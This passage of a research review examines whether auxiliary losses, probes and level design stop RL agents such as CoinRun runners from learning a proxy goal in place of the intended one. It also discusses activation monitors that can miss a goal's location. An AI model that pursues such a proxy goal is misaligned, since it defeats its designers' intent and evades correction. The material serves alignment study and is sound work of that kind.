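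Robinson and colleagues showed that a contrastive loss can reach its minimum while suppressing features. This need not contradict the point above, because in their setting one feature is enough to fill the whole representation, and the loss uses a fixed measure of similarity. Rakelly and colleagues assume that the encoder can reach the true maximum of the mutual information, which a practical contrastive loss only approximates. A network could therefore score well on that approximation and still fail to represent the coin.

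Rakelly and colleagues tested their results on a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They collected 50,000 steps of random play, trained an encoder with each objective, froze it and trained a new agent on top of it. The encoder trained on inverse information recorded the fruit's position poorly, and the agent using it learned more slowly and caught less fruit. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. The encoder trained without actions did no better than chance at revealing whether the gripper was open, because taking a random action at each step made the gripper's next state unpredictable from its current one. The encoder trained on forward information worked well in both games.

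The failure on the fruit partly reflects how the researchers set up the test. They penalized the inverse encoder for the total information it kept, because otherwise it could have kept the entire image and still predicted actions. The test shows what inverse information allows an encoder to drop when it is limited in how much it can keep. The state-only encoder lost the gripper without this penalty.

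The gap between the objectives widened when Rakelly and colleagues put ten colored circles in random places behind the game. Forward information still worked when the circles bounced predictably, but the researchers warn that it could fail with a more complex background. Maximizing forward information means encoding everything predictable, so a network of limited size might use up its capacity on the moving background and fail to encode the fruit.

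## Goals and proxies that never separate during training

Rakelly and colleagues' guarantee for forward information fails in CoinRun because the coin is always beside the end wall in the training levels. This is a problem for every kind of auxiliary loss. The argument for this is the report's own, although parts of it have precedents. Because the coin and the wall always appear together, no loss requires the encoder to record them separately. Even if the encoder does, nothing in the training data shows that the goal is the coin rather than the wall.

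### How much the coin adds

Conditional entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain one thing remains once another is known. For a coin at position c and a wall at position w, it is the average over wall positions of

Σ p(c | w) log₂ [1 / p(c | w)],

where the sum runs over the places the coin could be. Three sets of training levels give very different values:

| Where the coin is | Calculation | Conditional entropy |
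|---|---|---|
| Always at the wall | log₂ 1 | 0 bits |
| At the wall in 98% of levels, otherwise in one of 32 other equally likely places | 0.141 + 0.02 × 5 | about 0.24 bits |
| Always in one of 32 equally likely places | log₂ 32 | 5 bits |

In the middle row, the uncertainty about whether the coin has moved is 0.141 bits. The coin has moved in only 2% of levels, and in those levels its new position adds 5 bits.

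When the entropy is zero, the wall fully determines the coin's position, so a decoder can reconstruct both from an encoding of the wall alone. Likewise, if the encoder records only the coin, the decoder can reconstruct the wall. The model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss with or without a separate code for the coin.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, found a similar problem in a large world model they trained on video from 200 control tasks. Its encoder and decoder tend to redraw an unfamiliar scene as the nearest familiar one. In an unseen maze, for example, the agent and the goal may appear in the right places but among the walls of a maze from the training data. This happens before the model predicts anything. A CoinRun decoder could likewise draw a moved coin back at the wall.

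The usual design of these networks makes a redundant code less likely. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) notes that designers make an autoencoder's representation as small as they can while still reconstructing the training data adequately. Some losses also penalize redundancy. In *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) combined self-prediction with a penalty on correlations between different numbers in the representation, much like the one in R2-Dreamer. If one number tracks the wall and another tracks the coin, and the two always agree, their correlation is 1. With the weight of 0.005 that Lee and colleagues used, the pair adds 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 to the penalty. The encoder can avoid this by using the second number for something else. Their method beat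 the previous best score for encoders pretrained on unlabeled Atari frames by 10%, but that score measures learning from little experience, not redundancy in the features.

Methods that try to store each feature separately also have trouble with correlated features. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) gives the example of body height and foot size. The usual methods assume that features vary independently, so a model that stored height and foot size as separate numbers would generate some combinations that never occur in the data. Putting both features into one number fits the data better.

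*Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023) introduces an auxiliary loss with a weaker requirement: features may be correlated overall, but they should be independent once the previous value of one of them and the agent's last action are known. It was tested in simulated control tasks where the colors of objects were correlated with properties that affected how they moved. When the correlation changed, agents with the new loss earned 77% more reward on average than the same agents without it. An auxiliary loss can therefore reduce an agent's dependence on a misleading correlation. It is less clear that this loss would help if the correlation were perfect, because separate codes for the coin and the wall would then carry the same information, and the loss would penalize that overlap unless the previous step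 already explained it.

### Why the guarantees stop applying

Mutual information, like Gelada and colleagues' averaged losses, depends only on what occurs in the data. An encoder can therefore represent a level with a moved coin and an ordinary level identically without losing any forward information, even if the two levels require different actions.

Adding a few levels with moved coins would fill this gap in the data, but the coin would still have little effect on a reconstruction loss. In the earlier example of a 64 × 64 frame, leaving out the coin added 4 to the loss in each color channel. If the decoder gets the coin wrong in only 2% of frames, this adds an average of about 0.08 per channel. Training may stop before the network learns to correct an error this small.

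### One set of levels, two possible goals

Suppose the encoder does record the coin and the wall separately, and two designers each train an agent. One wants the agent to collect coins, and the other wants it to reach the end of the level. In every training level, both designers give a reward of 10 at the same moment. Their agents receive identical observations and rewards, so the same algorithm with the same random seed produces identical agents. When the coin moves, an agent can't go straight to both places, so at least one designer's agent will not do what that designer wanted.

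Giving both agents the same auxiliary loss does not help, because the loss uses the same observations and actions for both. It might change which designer gets the agent they wanted, but no loss computed from these levels can determine which designer's goal is right. That requires information from outside the levels, such as a person's answer when a method like concept extrapolation finds several goals that fit the training data.

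When the goal and its proxy never separate during training, the outcome depends on inductive bias, meaning the kinds of solution that the network and training algorithm tend to produce. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalized by color. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their maze agents more than color did. In both experiments, the training reward was equally consistent with either feature.

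The way an observation presents a feature can affect whether an agent learns the goal or the proxy. In one of the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, a mouse had to find cheese that nearly always lay on a dish. The observation was a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. When the cheese and the dish had one grid each, ordinary training was fairly robust even if few levels placed the cheese away from the dish. When the researchers added more grids showing the dish's position, agents became significantly more likely to pursue the dish.

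An auxiliary loss might have a similar effect. If it made the coin easier to read from the representation, the policy might learn to rely on the coin instead of the wall. But the loss could equally well make the wall easier to read, and the wall has the advantage of being larger. The designer would not know which of the two the loss had made the policy more likely to rely on.

### Moving the coin in a few levels

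Changing the training levels works much more reliably. Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, placing the coin at random in a different share of the training levels for each agent. They then counted how often each agent missed the coin and ran to the end in test levels. Random placement in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

These levels supply both kinds of missing information. The coin's position can no longer be predicted from the wall's, and the reward now depends on it, because an agent that runs past the coin misses out on 10 points. The sweep can't show how much each change contributed. Unrewarded video of levels with moved coins would supply only the first kind of information, which could lead an encoder to record the coin but wouldn't resolve the two designers' disagreement.

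The agents in the sweep had no auxiliary loss, so they learned about the coin from reward alone once it was moved in some training levels. If designers can include such levels and reward the agent correctly in them, an auxiliary loss may add little.

### Searching for distinguishing levels

Including a small share of distinguishing levels does not always prevent training from producing a policy that pursues the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why, using returns scaled between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses no return in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. If 2% of training levels are distinguishing, its average loss is at most 0.02. A training process that only guarantees a return within 0.03 of the best possible could therefore produce this policy.

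They propose training on regret, the difference between the best return possible in a level and the return the agent gets:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected return of a policy in level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those levels to reduce it. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is within reach but away from the proxy, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels.

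Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that minimizing worst-case regret works in the ideal case. If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including one in which the goal and the proxy nearly always differ.

The researchers tested the idea in three kinds of 13 × 13 maze. The proxy was the top-left corner in the first and the dish in the second. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests, and an agent trained where keys were scarce could learn to value keys for their own sake. The researchers varied the share of levels that distinguished the goal from the proxy from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

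Agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the wrong goal until the share of levels that separate the goal from the proxy reached about 10% in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. Longer training helped only slightly. With a share of 0.1% in the dish maze, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when trained past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares, agents trained for 1.5 billion steps were still less robust than agents trained with most of the regret-based methods for 200 million.

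One of the regret-based methods, prioritized level replay, stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. Both prevented the failure in the corner maze when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best return for each level, it was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000.

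The best possible return in a level is usually unknown, so a common substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved there. This worked badly in the key maze. Agents were unlikely to do well in distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimated regret was too low, and ACCEL did worse than training on random levels. Choosing levels with low returns instead of high regret also failed. In the corner maze, for most training mixtures, the cheese was out of reach in around 80% of the levels this adversary stored.

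None of these methods can amplify distinguishing levels that do not exist. When the share of such levels was zero, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits were allowed to create them, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. The methods also depend on the reward being correct in distinguishing levels. That assumption determines which of the two designers' goals is the intended one, because their rewards differ once the coin moves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases, and that if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, designers may need another approach, such as the help-seeking agents of Trinh and colleagues.

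### Encoders trained on wider data

The zero in the entropy table applies only to CoinRun's training levels, but an encoder can also learn from other images. In photographs and other games, coins appear in many places without an end wall beside them, so training on enough of those images favors representing coins separately from end walls.

Tests of pretrained encoders in reinforcement learning give mixed results. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers ten tasks and two algorithms that learn a world model, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. The researchers replaced part of each agent's encoder with a frozen encoder, such as CLIP or DINOv2, that had been trained on other images. They trained the agents on 80% of the possible variations in features such as color, size and position, and tested them on the rest. The pretrained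 encoders did not speed up learning or improve performance on the new variations, and encoders trained from scratch usually did better.

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced this result for mild changes but found the opposite for severe ones. They trained DreamerV3 agents to pick up objects with a robot arm, then changed the texture of the table, which had stayed the same throughout training. With an encoder trained from scratch, the agent's score fell by 106%, leaving it worse than random play. With a DINOv2 encoder that had only the last quarter of its layers fine-tuned, the score fell by 28%. In a driving task with night, fog and other severe conditions, scores fell by 87% with the encoder trained from scratch and by 33% with a frozen DINOv2.

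How much the encoder changes during task training also matters. When Jones and colleagues trained every layer of the pretrained encoders on the task, the agents failed on the new table texture much like agents trained from scratch. The encoders had also become very poor at classifying ordinary photographs, which suggests that they had lost much of what they had learned in pretraining. If the same happened in CoinRun, a pretrained encoder could start with a good representation of coins but lose it as the agent learned to run right. Freezing the encoder would prevent that, but a frozen encoder may lack information the task requires. The frozen CLIP agent had by far the lowest score in ordinary driving conditions, probably because CLIP's features contain little detail about where things are.

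All these tests changed how things looked and sometimes where they were, but none separated the goal from a proxy. In one task, the agent had to put a red cube on a green one, and the 2024 study varied the cubes' sizes and shades but not the instruction. The results support pretraining as a way to keep an agent competent in new surroundings, which would benefit an agent with the wrong goal just as much.

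Wider data could in principle also contain evidence about the goal, since game designers usually put coins in levels for players to collect. But an image encoder passes on visual features, not that convention, and a policy trained on ordinary CoinRun levels would still earn full reward by using the features of the wall. In a 2023 thesis cited by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Giulio Starace tried the more direct method of describing the task to agents in words. Such a description can distinguish the two designers' goals, because one would write "collect the coin" and the other "reach the end".

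## What probes find inside agents trained with auxiliary losses

CoinRun's ordinary levels don't require an encoder to record the coin separately from the wall, but a trained network may encode more than its losses require, and probes can show what it has encoded. Researchers have probed networks trained with most of the losses described above, though mainly for facts that, unlike the coin's position, affected the reward or varied independently in training.

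### How to build a probing study

Researchers should test a probe on whole episodes that it was not trained on. Neighboring frames of a game are nearly identical, so the probe could otherwise score well by recognizing levels from its training data.

Always guessing the most common label gives a low baseline for a probe's score. Probing an encoder with random weights usually gives a higher one, because even random filters preserve much of the information in the image. Training the same architecture directly on the labels shows how much the network could have learned.

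Probes are often very small, and the Sokoban probes in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* had only 160 or 1,440 parameters. Larger probes test something different. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) explains that a linear probe tests whether information is directly accessible, while a nonlinear probe tests whether it is present at all, even if it is entangled with other information.

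A control task can show that a probe is too powerful. The researcher assigns arbitrary labels to the inputs and trains the same probe to predict them. If the probe predicts these labels nearly as well as the real ones, it is probably memorizing, and its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the encoder.

None of these checks replaces an intervention on the activations, which is still needed to show that the agent uses the information.

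### Atari games and small objects

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, built a probing benchmark from 22 games. An Atari console keeps the state of a game in 128 bytes of memory. The researchers used commented source code to work out which bytes held variables such as the score and the ball's position, so they could label every frame automatically. They trained encoders on frames from random play, without any reward, then froze the encoders and trained a linear probe for each variable.

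| Variable | Most frequent answer | Untrained encoder | Reconstruction | Next-frame prediction | Contrastive (CPC) | Contrastive by patch (ST-DIM) | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of player's character | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
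| Score, clock, lives | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

*Average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false answers.*

Training the encoder with a variational autoencoder's reconstruction loss worked no better overall than leaving it untrained, and worked particularly poorly for small objects such as balls and missiles. Anand and colleagues explain that a loss summed over every pixel barely increases when the encoder misses the few pixels of a ball, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic about the coin. Predicting the next frame worked better, but also missed many small objects.

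ST-DIM, the researchers' own method, did best in every category. This contrastive loss matches each frame with small patches of the next frame, so an encoder that ignores part of the screen does badly on patches from that part. When the researchers compared only whole frames, the score for small objects fell from 0.51 to 0.37.

In the game Boxing, the choice of loss affected which facts probes could recover from the encoder, as well as how many. A clock on the screen counts down the round, and an encoder trained with a contrastive loss can match frames almost perfectly by reading the clock alone. Training with CPC, a contrastive loss that matches a frame with later ones, favored this easy feature. Probes recovered the clock with a score of 0.79 but the boxers' vertical positions with only 0.04. Next-frame prediction scored 0.27 for the clock and 0.42 or 0.43 for the vertical positions. ST-DIM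 had the highest clock score, 0.92, and still scored 0.37 and 0.38 for the vertical positions.

Anand and colleagues also probed PPO agents that had learned from reward alone. The agents' average score was 0.27, compared with 0.38 for an untrained encoder and 0.62 for ST-DIM on frames from PPO agents' play. These scores seem at first to strongly support the view that training on reward discards information.

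But the result for Pong suggests that the probes missed much of what the agents encoded. PPO agents won that game by 21 points, the largest possible margin, which they could hardly have done without tracking the ball. Yet probes on their features scored only 0.09, about the same as for an untrained encoder. The probes treated each of a variable's 256 possible values as a separate answer, and close guesses counted as wrong, so an agent could have encoded the ball's rough position without raising the score. The researchers call these results preliminary.

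### Losses trained alongside reward

Anand and colleagues trained their encoders on one loss at a time, whereas an auxiliary loss trains an encoder together with a reward-based loss. In *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) probed agents trained with both kinds of loss. The agents controlled simulated bodies from images, and the probes were used to recover the positions and speeds of the body parts. Some agents were trained with a self-predictive loss, some to predict the next observation, and some with both objectives.

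On three of the four tasks, the self-predictive loss made the current state of the body much easier to recover with a linear probe than observation prediction did. On the fourth, dog-trot, the advantage was smaller. The gap was largest on cheetah-run, where a two-legged robot has to run: the probe's squared error was 0.040 with self-prediction and 3.729 with observation prediction. Yet the agents that predicted observations ran better, scoring 854 against 684.

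This seems to contradict the theory that predicting observations requires a network to keep more information. The placement of the probes probably explains the result. Each network turns the image into a representation h, then combines h with the chosen action to form a representation z. The self-predictive loss acts directly on h, but the observation loss acts on z. With observation prediction on cheetah-run, a linear probe on z predicted the body's next state with an error of 1.587, far below the error of a probe on h predicting the current state. Since z gets its information about the image only through h, h probably contained much of the information that its probe missed, in a form that a linear probe could not extract.

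An agent's probe might do well only because the agent keeps its body in a few familiar poses, so Liu and colleagues trained separate probes on data from all three kinds of agent and averaged the errors. But they did not probe an agent trained on reward alone, so we can't tell from their results how much either loss added.

### Hidden states that the researcher knows exactly

James Allchin made that comparison in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, using a much simpler setting where he could measure knowledge of the state and success at the task separately. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves from one to another when it receives a symbol. The agent observes the symbols but never the state. It chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. It gets a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

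In the parity task, for example, the symbols are 0s and 1s, and the agent wins if the number of 1s is even at the end. In mod_5, the symbols spell out a binary number, and the agent wins if that number is divisible by 5. The state is the remainder so far. If the remainder is 3 and the next digit is 1, the new remainder is 2, because 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and 7 divided by 5 leaves 2.

Because the machine is known, a computer can work out the best possible success rate. If the machine is in state q with r symbols left, and the agent chooses each symbol with probability p, that rate is

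V(q, r) = p · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − p) · meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1),

where δ(q, a) is the state that follows q after symbol a. With no symbols left, V is 1 for an accepting state and 0 for any other. In parity, an agent that chooses the last symbol can always win, and otherwise it wins half the time. With p = 0.5, the best rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play wins half the time, which is 0.67 of the best rate. Allchin reports rewards on this relative scale.

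He measures knowledge of the state by the probe gap, which is a linear probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent state. He kept whole episodes out of the probe's training data and ran control tasks. He also trained the same recurrent network directly on the states. It reached an accuracy of 1.00 on his diagnostic tasks, even on sequences four times as long as those in training, so a low gap in a reinforcement learner meant the learner had failed to learn something it could have represented.

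Whether reward alone taught an agent the state depended heavily on the learning algorithm. On mod_3, which works like mod_5 but with division by 3, A2C, a weak algorithm, earned 0.51 with a probe gap of +0.02. PPO, with rewards credited in the same way, earned 0.96 with a gap of +0.34. Giving A2C five times as much training nearly closed the difference on mod_3 but had no effect on parity. PPO also fell short on harder counters. When it had to track the remainder after division by 11, its probe gap was only 0.31 times the gap reached with a loss that trained the network on the true state.

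Allchin then added losses that needed no labels. One trained the network to predict the symbol emitted at the current step. On parity and mod_3, this loss added nothing to what PPO had already learned and sometimes lowered the reward. Half of those symbols are random and carry no information about the state, so the network could learn little from predicting them.

The other loss gave better results. Allchin added a channel that displayed an extra symbol at every step, and the network had to predict this symbol before observing it. With some probability the symbol identified the machine's new state, and otherwise it was noise. The effects on mod_5 were as follows:

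| Extra channel | Prediction loss | Reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always noise | Yes | 0.50 | +0.14 |
| Reveals the state 10% of the time | No | 0.90 | +0.38 |
| Reveals the state 10% of the time | Yes | 0.93 | +0.47 |

A gap of +0.47 is about what a network trained on the true state achieved. The loss also raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80 on sequences longer than any in training, although the runs with the loss varied a good deal. But most of the improvement in the gap came from the more informative observations, which raised it by 0.24, while the loss added another 0.09. Predicting the channel did not help when it was pure noise.

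These figures come from one task, with five training runs per condition, or three for the noise-only channel. They are still the clearest evidence here that a label-free loss can make an agent's activations more informative than training on reward alone does with the same observations. They also fit the argument about conditional entropy, since the loss helped only when the data distinguished between the states. But in mod_5 the agent needed to know the state to win, so the experiment doesn't show that the same loss would preserve information the agent didn't need.

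### When agents fail the probe

Allchin also generated 153 new automata to find out which tasks produce agents that don't represent the state. He trained these agents with PPO and no auxiliary loss, and counted an automaton as a failure if the probes recovered, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over majority guessing. Of the automata, 103 were "permutation" automata, in which no symbol ever leads from two different states to the same one, so later symbols never erase a difference between earlier states. Agents failed on 86 of these and on 20 of the other 50.

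A possible reason is that random symbols hide the effect of early choices. In parity, a single random symbol makes odd and even equally likely again, so the final reward carries no information about what the agent did before that symbol. The kind of probe made little difference, since 103 of the 106 failures remained when Allchin replaced the linear probe with a small nonlinear network.

Agents that succeed without encoding the state would be the important cases for goal misgeneralization, but they were rare. Only 2 of the 106 failures to encode it had a reward of at least 0.85. Most agents that lacked the state also played badly, so they resemble incompetent agents more than CoinRun's skillful runner.

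The reverse also happened. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe gap was +0.62 but the reward was only 0.41. Reward was weakly related to what the probes recovered, so a person watching the agent could not have distinguished this failure from one caused by not knowing the state.

To test whether agents used a state that probes could decode, Allchin edited it in their activations. In seven policies that had learned the state with the help of an auxiliary loss, the edit produced the expected action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. Five other policies were trained on reward alone, in a task where the sequence had to end in 101. In two of them, editing the state worked no better than a random edit, even though probes could decode it.

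### Auxiliary losses with supervised targets

Some auxiliary losses train the network on supplied facts, such as the outcome of a game or the true position of an object. *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) adds losses of this kind to MuZero, an algorithm that learns a model of a game and uses it to search ahead. The added losses train the network to predict the winner and the players' ranking in Skyjo, a card game in which each player has 12 cards, most of them face down at first, and tries to finish with a low total. *SkyNet* also adds "ego conditioning", which gives the network information about whose point of view to take.

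The new agent lost most of its games against the standard one early in training but eventually won 75.3%. Haile then probed both for the total value of the face-down cards, using R² as the score. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that. The standard agent scored zero or below. The new agent reached 0.076 for its own hidden cards and 0.168 for its opponent's.

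These signals are weak, and the auxiliary losses may not have caused them. The probes' scores were positive only for activations recorded after the ego conditioning. Before that step, probes on the same network did no better than guessing the average, even though the auxiliary losses had trained it too. Haile did not train separate agents with only the losses or only the conditioning.

The probe may also have relied on the number of face-down cards, which is visible. A player with ten face-down cards usually has a higher hidden total than a player with two, because the average card in the deck is worth about 5 points. The number of face-down cards was easy to decode from the activations, with an R² of 0.845 after conditioning. A good baseline would have predicted the hidden total from that number alone.

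Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, made the probe part of training. He trained a recurrent network to predict what would happen next in Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between pipes. The network received only the distances to nearby obstacles, in compressed form. Its loss was

L = L_pred + λ Σ (W_k r_t − f_{k,t})²,

where r_t is the network's hidden state at time t, f_{k,t} is the true value of feature k, such as the bird's speed, and W_k is a linear probe. The second term penalizes the network when the probe can't recover a feature.

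As expected, adding the probe term made the features in the loss easier to decode. It also improved the network's predictions, about as much as doubling the network's size would have. More surprisingly, features that were not in the loss became easier to decode than from an untrained network, which did not happen when the network was trained on prediction alone.

Zahorodnii did not use the game's reward, so his experiment doesn't show what happens when a policy shares the network. His work and Haile's also provide less evidence about label-free losses than Allchin's does, because their training targets included information that was not explicit in the observations. Supervised targets could help preserve a goal feature, but someone would first have to realize that the feature mattered and label it. Even then, a network trained to predict the coin's position in CoinRun's ordinary levels could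 do so by locating the wall.

### A language model before and after reasoning

A probe's results can also depend on when the activations are recorded. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through grid mazes described in text. They recorded its activations just before and just after it reasoned about a move. A nonlinear probe then classified each square of the maze as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

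Before reasoning, the probe was right about 75% of the time. In mazes of 11 × 11 squares, a linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time, so most of this information was not linearly accessible. The decoded map was imprecise, but even in the largest mazes the best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. After reasoning, accuracy fell to 60%, and the agent and the goal became harder to locate.

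The next move, by contrast, became easier to decode after reasoning. A separate decoder predicted it correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% from those afterward. For sequences of five or more moves, the earlier activations worked better, though accuracy was only 7.3% for five moves. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the maze toward choosing its next action. A monitor that read only the later activations might therefore miss the goal's location, even if the model had represented it before reasoning.

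Arghal and colleagues also used the decoded maps to study why the model made mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one. These moves look like the result of a wrong map rather than a wrong goal. This use of probes is promising, but some of the map errors may have come from the probe rather than the model. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the decoded one.

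Some mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model associated keys with progress in games. The map probes had no category for keys, so they can't show how the model represented this one.

Editing the activations gave weaker results than reading them. The researchers replaced activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing a single layer at the points where the probes had worked had no effect.

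Pretraining also makes it harder to measure what an auxiliary loss adds to a language model, because the model may already represent the state. When Allchin adapted his automata for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, a probe could identify the state in one task with 87% balanced accuracy before any reinforcement learning, compared with at most 20% by chance. A researcher would therefore have to compare probe accuracy after training with accuracy in the pretrained model, rather than with chance.

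### What a readable feature proves

A successful probe shows that an agent has information but doesn't show that it will act well on it. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduced a label-free world model for a simple navigation task, and a linear probe recovered the agent's position with a correlation of 0.998. Yet the model's developers had found that it planned worse than another model whose probe scores were no better. They suspected that the problem lay in how the system predicted the future or planned, rather than in its representation.

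A failed probe proves even less. The Pong players must have had some information about the ball even though the probe didn't find it, and a linear probe missed most of the language model's map. Before concluding that an encoder has lost a feature, a researcher should at least try a nonlinear probe and look at earlier layers.

None of the studies in this section probed for a goal feature that was redundant in training. Many of the Atari variables were irrelevant to the reward, but they were not perfect copies of something else on the screen. The agents needed the remainder in mod_5 and the goal square in the maze to succeed. Hilton and colleagues' coin detector is closer to the evidence needed, as are the maze network's cheese channels to a lesser extent, but both come from agents trained without auxiliary losses.

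The missing experiment would train CoinRun agents on ordinary levels, some with different auxiliary losses and one on reward alone. Researchers would then freeze the networks and probe every layer for the coin's position in levels where it had moved, using an untrained encoder as a baseline. The results of editing the activations would need a different interpretation from the one in Allchin's study. If an agent has learned to run right, changing the encoded position of the coin may not affect its actions, even if the network represents that position accurately. That result would mean the policy doesn't use the coin's position, though a monitor could still read it from the activations.

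## Whether the retained information helps when the goal changes

Transfer tests check whether a new policy can use the information an encoder has kept. Suppose an agent has learned to reach the bottom-left corner of an open grid. One square is three steps right and two up from that corner, and another is two right and three up. Both are five steps from the goal, and moving left or down from either brings the agent closer, so an encoder could merge the two squares without reducing the agent's reward. If a researcher freezes the encoder and moves the goal to the square three right and three up from the corner, the agent has to go up from the first square and right from the second. A policy that can't tell the squares apart will often choose the wrong move. If a new policy learns the correct move from both, the encoder must have kept a distinction that the old reward didn't require.

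However, the new policy in a transfer test receives the correct reward signal, which a misgeneralizing agent in deployment does not. Success therefore shows only that designers could retrain the agent efficiently once they knew its goal was wrong.

### One maze, 173 goals

Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) tested whether representations learned for one goal help with others in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach one square of a 15 × 15 maze using DQN, an algorithm that learns Q-values. They then froze each agent's encoder, discarded the network that computed the Q-values and trained a new one for each of 173 possible goal squares, including the original. They counted transfer as successful only if the new network learned faster than an agent that started from scratch.

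Each agent had either no auxiliary loss or one of eight. Five of the losses each trained the network on a different task: reconstructing the image, predicting the next representation, predicting a discounted sum of future representations, predicting the reward, and reporting the agent's coordinates. A sixth was contrastive. The last two trained the network to estimate values for extra goals, either one in the center of the maze or five in the center and corners.

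Wang and colleagues also compared two kinds of unit in the encoder's last layer. ReLU, the standard kind, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The fuzzy tiling activation (FTA) sorts each number into one of 20 bins and activates only the units for that bin and its close neighbors. This turns 32 numbers into 640, most of them zero. The researchers trained each combination of loss and unit settings five times, which produced 150 representations, and tested each one on all 173 goals.

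ReLU encoders trained on reward alone did worse on the new goals than learning from scratch, and many of those trained with auxiliary losses did no better than scratch. Many ReLU encoders worked very well for goals close to the original but badly for distant ones. Training on the five extra goals gave the best ReLU results. Almost all the encoders with FTA, a sparse activation, beat learning from scratch, with or without an auxiliary loss, and the new goal's distance from the original made little difference. Switching from ReLU to FTA had a bigger effect than adding any of the auxiliary losses. ReLU layers with 640 units followed the same pattern as the smaller ones, so the number of units does not explain FTA's advantage.

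No auxiliary loss was best in both ReLU and FTA networks. Predicting the sum of future representations was among the best choices with FTA but among the worst with ReLU. The extra goals helped ReLU networks and hurt FTA networks. Reconstruction and reward prediction were generally not useful. The contrastive method worked well, but ReLU agents did about as well with randomly shifted images and no contrastive loss.

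### What the best representations had in common

Wang and colleagues measured six properties of each representation. The most relevant here is diversity, which is high when an encoder separates states that have similar values. For two states, let d_v be the difference between their values and d_s the distance between their representations, each divided by its largest value in the data. Then

diversity = 1 − average of min[d_v / (d_s + 0.01), 1],

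where the average runs over pairs of states. Suppose two squares have a d_v of 0.1. If their representations are also close together, with a d_s of 0.1, the ratio is about 0.91 and the pair adds little to diversity. If d_s is 0.8, the ratio is only 0.12. An encoder specialized for one goal can represent squares of similar value in similar ways, but a new goal may give those squares very different values.

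ReLU encoders had low to medium diversity, and those with less of it transferred worse. Every FTA encoder had higher diversity than any ReLU encoder. The representations that transferred best also had these properties:

- The value changed gradually across the representation, so the new network had a simple function to learn.
- States one step apart tended to have more similar representations than randomly chosen states.
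- Sparsity was moderate, and so was orthogonality, the extent to which the representations of different states point in unrelated directions.

The best representations never had extreme values of any property. These results are correlational, so forcing an encoder to have one of these properties might not improve transfer.

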